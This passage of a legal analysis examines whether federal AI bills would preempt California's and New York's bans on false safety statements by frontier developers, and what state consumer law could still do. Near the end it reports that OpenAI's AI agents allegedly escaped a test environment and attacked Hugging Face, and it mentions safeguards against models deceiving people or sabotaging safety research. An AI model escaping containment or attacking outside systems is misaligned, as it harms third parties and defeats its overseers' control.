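Some federal statutes bar only state requirements that add to the federal ones or differ from them. Under such a statute, a state may impose a *parallel requirement*, one that matches a federal duty, and punish companies that violate it. If such a statute required developers to publish frameworks and test results and to be truthful in them, California and New York could defend their false-statement provisions without relying on an exception. That defense would work only where there was a matching federal duty, and the federal bills so far leave many false statements uncovered.

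### The federal duties

The June 2026 draft and the July FRONTIER Act would copy much of SB 53 into federal law. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, section 111 of the June draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and follow a framework. Frontier developers would also have to publish a report with each new model. Violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day, and federal and state attorneys general could seek injunctions.

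Neither that summary nor the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the draft with state laws mentions a ban on false statements. This is weak evidence that the draft lacked one, because the sponsors' summary of the July bill also omits a ban the bill contains. Under section 4(e) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a frontier developer may not, in a transparency report, "knowingly make an inaccurate statement about, or convey a false impression regarding" any subject the report must cover. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt, as in SB 53.

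| | FRONTIER Act, section 4(e) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker** | Any frontier developer | Any frontier developer on risk; large ones on their frameworks |
| **Statements** | Only those in a transparency report | Any, in any setting |
| **Materiality** | Not required | Required |
| **State of mind** | Knowing; exempt if in good faith and reasonable | Exempt if in good faith and reasonable |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation for each day | $1 million per violation; large developers only |
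| **Who may sue** | U.S. attorney general; state attorneys general who opt in | California's attorney general |

Two other parts of the July bill penalize false filings. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would be liable for a material misrepresentation or omission in a report responding to an outside verifier's assessment. A large developer would owe $10,000 a day for a false registration statement. The bill does not specifically forbid a developer to lie in an advertisement, an interview or testimony.

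State attorneys general could enforce section 4(e) after opting in to receive developers' safety reports. They would normally have to notify the U.S. attorney general before suing, and the U.S. attorney general could intervene. While a federal suit was pending, a state could not file its own suit against the same developer over the same violation, and any such suit it had already filed would be put on hold. California could therefore seek larger penalties for a lie in a transparency report than SB 53 allows, and from smaller developers too, but the federal government could take over the case.

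### Peanuts and parallel duties

The leading decision on parallel requirements is *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005). Dow sold a weedkiller called Strongarm, and its label recommended it "in all areas where peanuts are grown." Texas farmers alleged that it stunted their peanuts in alkaline soil and that Dow knew or should have known it would. Their claims included fraud and failure to warn.

The pesticide clause that later defeated the Roundup claim in *Durnell* bars state labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The Supreme Court agreed with Dow that the fraud and warning claims, which depended on the label, enforced labeling requirements. But the federal statute already forbids false or misleading pesticide labels. The Court held that the farmers could sue under Texas law if it required no more than that, even though the federal statute gave them no right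 to sue. A state remedy for breaking an equivalent rule gives manufacturers another reason to obey the rule without adding a requirement.

The Court required the two rules to be equivalent in substance, though not identical in wording, so that a company could not be liable under state law for a label that federal law allowed. It sent the case back for the lower court to compare Texas law with the federal standard.

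An agency's decision can make a state duty differ from the federal one. In *Durnell*, the federally approved label carried no cancer warning, so a state duty to include one added to the federal requirements. The July bill would let a new under secretary of commerce prescribe the format of transparency reports. If a developer reported a score exactly as the under secretary required, a state would have trouble arguing that the report was misleading because it left out some other score.

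### Is SB 53's ban equivalent?

Suppose Congress enacted section 4(e) with a clause like the pesticide statute's. The state's strongest case would be the *understated test result*, in which the hypothetical developer Northmere reported 4 successes on biological-weapons tasks instead of 14. Northmere published the number in a transparency report, and the federal bill requires that report to include the results of each risk assessment.

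The main difficulty is the word "knowingly," which most naturally means that a developer breaks the federal rule only if it knows the statement is inaccurate. Northmere had no reasonable grounds for believing the figure of 4, but that does not prove it knew the figure was wrong. If nobody had checked the test logs, Northmere would be liable under SB 53 but not under section 4(e). Under *Bates*, California could then punish a deliberate lie in the report but not a careless error.

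California could reply that this reading makes the federal exemption almost redundant, since a company can hardly act in good faith when it makes a statement it knows is inaccurate. A court could avoid that redundancy by reading "knowingly" to mean only that the company made the statement on purpose, which would make the federal and state standards nearly the same. The argument is reasonable, but courts usually apply "knowingly" to the facts that make conduct wrongful, and they accept some redundancy in statutes.

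The state could also argue that a report with a false result violates the separate federal duty to include the results, even if the company did not know the result was false. That reading would make the knowledge requirement in section 4(e) pointless for test results, so a court would probably reject the argument.

SB 53's materiality requirement creates no such problem. The federal ban covers both trivial and serious inaccuracies, so a state rule that punishes only serious ones requires nothing more.

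Section 4(e) does not cover Northmere's marketing claim that it had run every test in its framework, because the company made the claim on a sales page. The federal ban would probably cover the same sentence in the company's transparency report, which must describe the steps taken under the framework. For a federal duty that covers the sales page, the state would have to rely on the FTC Act, which forbids deceptive marketing. Relying on that act would help only if the preemption clause compared state law with federal law in general. The pesticide clause compares state law only with requirements under the pesticide statute, and an AI statute that copied this wording would exclude the FTC Act from the comparison.

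The testimony to a state legislative committee has no federal counterpart in the bill or the FTC Act. A federal clause that bars additional state requirements would therefore preempt the risk clause as applied to that testimony, unless an exception applied.

The laws also cover different companies. Under the July bill, a large developer needs over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, both measured with its affiliates over three years. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent only $400 million on AI would be a large developer under California's law but not under the federal bill. It would have no federal duty to publish a framework, so California's ban on lying about one would not correspond to any federal framework duty. Even for companies that are large developers under both laws, the federal framework duty would begin no earlier than a year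 after enactment, while the bill's preemption section contains no such delay.

### A clause that bars any state law on the subject

The argument from *Bates* depends on the words "in addition to or different from." The Court pointed out that the cigarette clause, which bars any state requirement "based on smoking and health," does not contain them. When Congress displaces every state law on a subject, even a state rule identical to the federal one is preempted.

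The Supreme Court applied similar logic in *Arizona v. United States* (2012), a case about implied preemption. Arizona had made it a state crime to break certain federal alien-registration rules. The Court struck the provision down because Congress had reserved the whole field, which barred even state rules parallel to federal standards.

The June draft's clause on laws "specifically regulating" model development does not exempt state laws that match federal duties, so it would preempt SB 53's ban on false statements if that ban regulated development. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted to combine a federal duty of care with an override of state AI laws. An override covering every state law on AI safety would also preempt state rules that match federal ones.

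The July bill, which bars "new substantive obligations," falls between these types. If "new" means going beyond federal law, a state ban that matched section 4(e) would survive, much as Texas law could in *Bates*. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan listed SB 53 and RAISE as targets even though both already contained most of the bill's duties, so the sponsors evidently did not think such similarity would protect a state law from preemption. Their bill also lets states enforce the federal ban, which a developer could cite as a sign that Congress wanted states to use only the federal rule.

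### Geier and the limits of an exception

An exception would let the state avoid this comparison, but the state could still lose because of conflict preemption. The leading authority is *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Alexis Geier was hurt when her 1987 Honda Accord, which had seat belts but no airbag, hit a tree. The Court held, five to four, that the statute's savings clause for common-law liability did not prevent ordinary conflict preemption.

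A state duty to install airbags would have conflicted with the federal government's reasons for its standard. The Department of Transportation had required automatic protection in only some 1987 cars and let carmakers choose between airbags and other devices. It wanted a mix of devices introduced gradually, partly because it feared that the public would reject a single mandatory system.

A developer could use *Geier* against SB 53 even if a federal exception covered the ban. Its strongest argument would be that Congress limited section 4(e) to knowing falsehoods so that developers would publish test results without fearing penalties for honest mistakes. A state penalty for carelessness might discourage those disclosures. The developer could also argue that a suit under SB 53 would avoid the federal government's power to pause state cases.

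The state would have good answers to the first argument. SB 53 also excuses reasonable honest mistakes, and a developer can obey both laws by checking its figures. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court allowed a suit over a lap-only seat belt even though federal rules let the carmaker choose that design, because preserving the choice was not a significant objective of the rules. A developer would therefore need evidence that protecting careless statements was a significant federal objective, and section 4(e) itself provides none. The argument about enforcement is stronger, because the bill sets out in detail how state and federal suits should fit together.

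According to Hashim and colleagues, three late-2026 bills would spare stronger state laws. Even those bills might not rule out conflict preemption, which Congress would have to address separately to protect the state bans fully.

### Lies to a federal agency

The other obstacle comes from *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001). Patients said that bone screws in their spines had injured them, and they sued a consultant who had helped the manufacturer get clearance for the screws from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They alleged that the application had falsely described the screws as meant for arm and leg bones, and that the agency would not have cleared them if it had known the truth.

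All nine justices agreed that federal law preempted the claims. The majority reasoned that the relationship between a federal agency and a company it regulates is "inherently federal in character," so no presumption against preemption applied. It added that the FDA had its own powers to punish fraud and needed discretion in using them, and that state lawsuits would push applicants to submit unnecessary documents for fear that a jury might later find their disclosures inadequate.

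*Buckman* would be strongest against a state that punished a false statement to the Commerce Department. The July bill would require large developers to send the under secretary regular confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. SB 53's risk clause covers any statement about catastrophic risk, whoever receives it, so it would apply to a lie in one of those summaries. But California would probably lose, because the federal government has its own interest in policing that lie, and 18 U.S.C. § 1001 already makes it a crime to lie knowingly and willfully to a federal agency about a material fact.

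The state could distinguish *Buckman* by pointing out that the medical-device laws generally reserve enforcement to the federal government, while the July bill lets state attorneys general enforce its reporting duties. This weakens the developer's argument, but letting states enforce the federal rule does not clearly permit them to impose a separate penalty for deceiving a federal office.

A false statement to the public is different because the state would be protecting the people who read it. If Northmere published a false test score, California would not need to prove that the Commerce Department had relied on it or would have acted differently. Northmere could argue that it published the report only because federal law required it. That argument would matter if the state's claim existed solely because of the federal duty, as the patients' claims did in *Buckman*, but a ban on misleading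 the public also applies to voluntary reports.

Courts in medical-device cases have said that state claims must fit through a "narrow gap." The company's conduct must violate federal law, because otherwise the claim would add to the federal requirements. But the claim cannot rest only on that violation, or *Buckman* would bar it. A suit over a deliberate lie in a transparency report could fit through this gap, because the lie would violate both section 4(e) and an independent state rule against misleading people.

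*Buckman* would not apply to the testimony, because Northmere's policy director spoke to a state legislature and section 1001 covers only matters before the federal government. Federal law might still preempt the state ban as applied to the testimony, but only through a preemption clause or some other conflict.

### SB 53's own deference to federal law

SB 53 lets federal rules replace its own only for incident reports. Under section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the federal rule must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and the developer must declare that it intends to follow the federal rule. The July bill sets a 72-hour deadline, which is stricter than California's 15 days, so the bill's reporting rule might qualify if Congress left the state duty in force.

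A developer that fully complied with federal transparency rules would therefore still have to obey the false-statement ban, unless federal law preempted it. The legislature let federal rules substitute for state ones elsewhere but not here, which suggests that it meant the ban to apply alongside federal law.

The act does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A contract requiring secrecy about a military model would rarely excuse a lie, because the developer could keep the secret by declining to comment.

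The incident-reporting option also creates a parallel requirement, because a developer that chooses to follow a designated federal rule violates California's act if it fails to meet that rule. The legislature could likewise rewrite the false-statement ban to forbid whatever statements a federal ban forbids. This would remove the mismatch over "knowingly" and satisfy *Bates*. But the state claim would then depend on the federal violation, which would invite a challenge under *Buckman*, and the ban would no longer cover advertisements and testimony unless Congress covered them too.

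## What could attorneys general still do under ordinary consumer law?

If Congress preempts the false-statement provisions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act but spares general deception statutes, as most of the proposals would, California and New York could still sue a developer that lied to its customers about safety. If many people read the lie, the penalties could exceed those in the AI acts. The states would have far less legal recourse against a developer that lied to a legislature or a regulator.

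### Two routes through California's Unfair Competition Law

Preemption of SB 53 would affect the UCL's "unlawful" and "fraudulent" branches differently. An "unlawful" claim based on SB 53's ban would probably fail if the ban were preempted, as the email cases suggest.

The state could still base a UCL claim on a violation of another law. A breach of the False Advertising Law automatically counts as unfair competition, and California courts also let plaintiffs base UCL claims on federal statutes. If Congress enacted something like section 4(e) of the July FRONTIER Act, which forbids knowing falsehoods in transparency reports, the attorney general could try to sue under the UCL for violations of it. The developer would cite *Buckman* to argue that the claim is preempted because it would exist only by virtue of a federal duty. It would add that the bill already gives state attorneys general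 a way to enforce section 4(e).

A "fraudulent" claim avoids these difficulties because it does not depend on a violation of another law. The state could prove, without mentioning SB 53, that Northmere, the hypothetical developer, deceived customers when it claimed to have run every test in its framework. The framework would only be evidence of what the company had promised.

Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalty, but district attorneys and the attorneys of the largest cities can also seek penalties under the UCL (its penalty section is reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Civil Penalty for Violation of Chapter*, 2026). The UCL has no revenue threshold, so its penalties also apply to the smaller developers that SB 53's penalty section leaves out.

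### New York's statutes

New York's attorney general would rely mainly on sections 349 and 350 of the General Business Law. Section 349 allows the attorney general to ask a court to stop a deceptive practice and to return money the business obtained through it, directly or indirectly (FindLaw). Before suing, the office must normally give the business five business days to explain why it should not be sued.

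*Businesses Beware* (Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that the FAIR Business Practices Act, in force since February 17, 2026, also lets the attorney general challenge "unfair" and "abusive" conduct. A practice can be unfair without involving a lie. As enacted, the act defined a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that no larger benefit outweighs, and it counted injury to people who are not consumers. That could matter in a case about an AI disaster, where most victims would be bystanders. But the March 2026 amendment restored the requirement that the conduct be consumer-oriented, so it is unclear how far the state could now apply the act to such a case.

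Section 349's defense for businesses that comply with federal rules would matter more if a federal agency began to regulate developers' safety reports. Reporting a false test score would presumably not comply with any such rule, but reporting a misleading score in a federally approved format might comply.

Executive Law section 63(12) is broader in some ways. It lets the attorney general sue over "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" or persistent fraud or illegality in the conduct of a business (New York State Senate, *General duties*, 2025). Fraud includes any deception, misrepresentation or concealment. Conduct counts as repeated if it affects more than one person, so a single false claim on a public website could qualify.

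The word "illegal" in section 63(12) works much like "unlawful" in the UCL. New York could base a section 63(12) claim on a violation of section 349, but not on a violation of a RAISE ban that federal law had preempted. A court can order an injunction, restitution and damages under section 63(12), but the section itself sets no penalty per violation.

### What one false claim could cost

The maximum penalties in the general statutes look much smaller than the $1 million or more in the AI acts. The UCL and the False Advertising Law each allow up to $2,500 per violation, and because California treats these penalties as cumulative, the same conduct can cost $5,000. *Civil penalty* (New York State Senate, 2023) also sets a $5,000 maximum for a violation of New York's section 349 or 350.

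The comparison depends on how a court counts violations. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sellers, California's Supreme Court held that the number of violations depends on how many people received the misrepresentations, not on how many falsehoods each person heard. Later courts have varied the method to suit the facts. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted the marketing materials the company circulated and imposed $1,250, half the maximum, for each violation of either statute.

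Suppose Northmere's false claim about its tests stayed on its website for a year. In that time, 20,000 people in California and 12,000 in New York read the page, and 900 California businesses and 600 New York businesses bought access to the model.

| How the court counts | California, UCL and False Advertising Law | New York, section 349 or 350 |
|---|---|---|
| One violation for the claim | $5,000 | $5,000 |
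| One for each buyer | 900 × $5,000 = $4.5 million | 600 × $5,000 = $3 million |
| One for each reader | 20,000 × $5,000 = $100 million | 12,000 × $5,000 = $60 million |
| AI act, one violation | $1 million | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

If courts counted each buyer as a separate violation, 200 violations in either state would match the $1 million penalty in the AI acts, and 600 in New York would match the $3 million penalty for a repeat violation.

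Actual awards would be lower. *Business and Professions Code section 17536*, published by Public.law, requires courts to impose a penalty for every violation of the False Advertising Law but lets them set the amount based on the circumstances. At the rate in the Johnson & Johnson case, the total for California's buyers would be $2.25 million. A $100 million penalty for one sentence on a website would also be hard to defend under the Constitution's ban on excessive fines.

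If Northmere instead sold access through ten negotiated contracts in each state, California's maximum penalty would be only $50,000, assuming the court counted buyers. New York might collect nothing, because a court might not consider the sales consumer-oriented. Penalties under general consumer law grow with the audience, whereas SB 53's penalty depends on the severity of the violation. A lie about biological weapons in a document that a dozen customers read might therefore cost a company far less under the UCL than under SB 53.

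### Court orders and refunds

General consumer law could also get customers some of their money back. If Northmere's 600 New York buyers had each paid $20,000, the state could ask for up to $12 million in restitution. Northmere would answer that the model worked as expected and that a full refund would be a windfall. If the evidence showed that the safety claim had raised the price by 5 percent, a court might limit restitution to $600,000.

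An injunction may matter more to a large company than either sum, but it could raise its own preemption problem. An order forbidding Northmere to repeat its false claim adds nothing to the general duty not to deceive, but an order to publish corrected test results looks more like a state disclosure rule, which the July FRONTIER Act's clause on risk transparency would forbid.

A suit that Texas filed in October 2026 shows how far a request for an injunction can go. The state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's deceptive trade practices law, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT as safe while its safeguards were failing (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). Texas seeks up to $10,000 per violation and an injunction under which a court-appointed expert would approve OpenAI's new models. The Texas statute is general, so an exception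 for general laws would probably protect the claim. But the July bill also preempts state requirements on third-party auditing, and a developer could argue that a judge should not impose by injunction what the state legislature could not enact.

### The suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general have long maintained that existing law covers AI companies. In his November 2025 letter opposing preemption, California Attorney General Rob Bonta cited a legal advisory from his office on applying the state's current laws to AI. Earlier that year, the law firm Kelley Drye predicted that attorneys general would use their deception statutes where they could, whatever happened to the House moratorium.

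The moratorium's supporters did not dispute that power. Representative Jay Obernolte, who helped draft it, told Privacy Daily in May 2025 that it exempted broad rules such as consumer protection (*House Republican*). State rules on deceptive business practices would remain enforceable, he said, "as long as they don't specifically target artificial intelligence." The remark supports suits under the UCL but weakens the case for those under SB 53's false-statement ban. Courts give little weight to a single legislator's comments, but Obernolte later led the July FRONTIER Act, whose exception for general laws draws the same distinction.

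The case closest to the subject of SB 53 is one that California Attorney General Bonta filed against OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. That July, AI agents running on the company's experimental models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI gave customers and the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. He also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies.

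Those allegations closely resemble breaches of SB 53's risk clause and framework clause. The caption of the complaint cites only the UCL and the state's public-nuisance statute, but a prosecutor can borrow SB 53 under the UCL without naming it in the caption, so the act may still play a part. The allegation that OpenAI misled its customers would not require SB 53.

The nuisance claim does not depend on deception. Bonta argues that OpenAI endangered the public by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, and he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up the resulting profits (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards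 that followed the attack. No court has yet ruled on whether the assurances were deceptive.

If Congress preempted state rules on model development, OpenAI would have a better argument against the nuisance claim than against the deception claim, because a judge who ordered different testing practices would be regulating development directly. But the June 2026 draft would have preserved common-law remedies and laws of general applicability, and a nuisance suit plausibly fits both categories. The law firm McGuireWoods expected prosecutors and regulators to keep using existing fraud, securities and consumer-protection law against AI-related statements whether or not the draft passed.

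States without a frontier AI law are already relying on general statutes. In August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to OpenAI that the Hugging Face attack might have violated consumer-protection statutes. They told the company to preserve its records and to stop internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced cyberattacks. States have also sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on ordinary users. Florida's suit, filed on June 1, includes claims for deceptive practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). By mid-October eight states had accused OpenAI of harming children and deceiving adults, according to Phillips (2026). These cases may establish how deception law applies to safety claims about AI, but SB 53 does not cover most of the harms alleged in them.

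Private groups have also sued under the UCL. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits ask a California court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their case relies on quotes from executives who have warned of catastrophe, and they argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent it. The nonprofits may have trouble staying in court because Proposition 64 limits private UCL suits to people who have lost money or property, a requirement that does not apply to an attorney general.

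### Lies that no customer hears

The largest loss would be the power to punish lies that have no consumer audience, such as the Northmere policy director's testimony to a state legislative committee. The UCL and section 349 almost certainly do not cover that testimony.

New York's section 63(12) might cover Northmere's false testimony, because it does not mention consumers and a single false statement to a whole committee affects more than one person. Northmere would argue that testifying is not "carrying on" its business and raise the free-speech objections that *Alvarez* supports. Even if the state won, it could collect no penalty under the section and no restitution, since nobody had paid anything because of the testimony. It could get little more than an order not to repeat the lie.

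Securities law fills part of the gap, because it protects investors rather than consumers. Companies file a registration statement before they sell shares to the public. The nonprofits' complaint quotes Anthropic's, in which the company warns that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the insurance industry can cover. If Northmere put its false claim about testing in such a document, federal regulators could act, and so could New York under the Martin Act, its securities-fraud law. The state would have to show that the claim mattered to investors, which should not be hard if a disaster could bankrupt the company. The Martin Act would not cover the testimony unless Northmere used it to promote its securities.

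### Proving that the risk matters to buyers

Under ordinary consumer law, a state would have to persuade a judge that a lie about catastrophic risk could affect a reasonable customer's decision, even though most people in danger are not customers. *Kasky* helps California on this point, but New York has no equally clear precedent. The suit over Hugging Face could help, because the alleged danger was to outsiders whose systems OpenAI's agents might attack. A ruling that OpenAI's customers would care about that danger would support similar claims about other catastrophic risks.

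### Checking a claim against a framework

If Congress also preempted the duty to publish a framework, prosecutors would lose a public document against which to check a developer's claims. A dispute in February 2026 shows how much can depend on that document's wording. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It was the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The framework required special safeguards to keep such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project said OpenAI had apparently not put them in place.

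OpenAI denied the violation, arguing that the framework required those safeguards only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, which the model lacked. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, only substitutes. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there appears to have been no public penalty under SB 53 since.

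The main allegation was that OpenAI had not followed its framework, which is a separate violation from lying about it. But OpenAI's spokesperson also said publicly that the company had completed its full process, which is a statement about compliance. If the Midas Project were right about the framework, OpenAI's best defense under the false-statement ban would be that it had read an unclear sentence reasonably and in good faith. Good faith is no defense under the UCL's "fraudulent" branch, but the state would have to show that the statement was likely to deceive the public.

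The Midas Project could make its case because it could read the framework and compare it with the model's safety report. A developer could keep both documents private if no state or federal law required it to publish them. An attorney general would then have to obtain the company's records by subpoena. California served one on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In the November complaint, Bonta says the company has answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.
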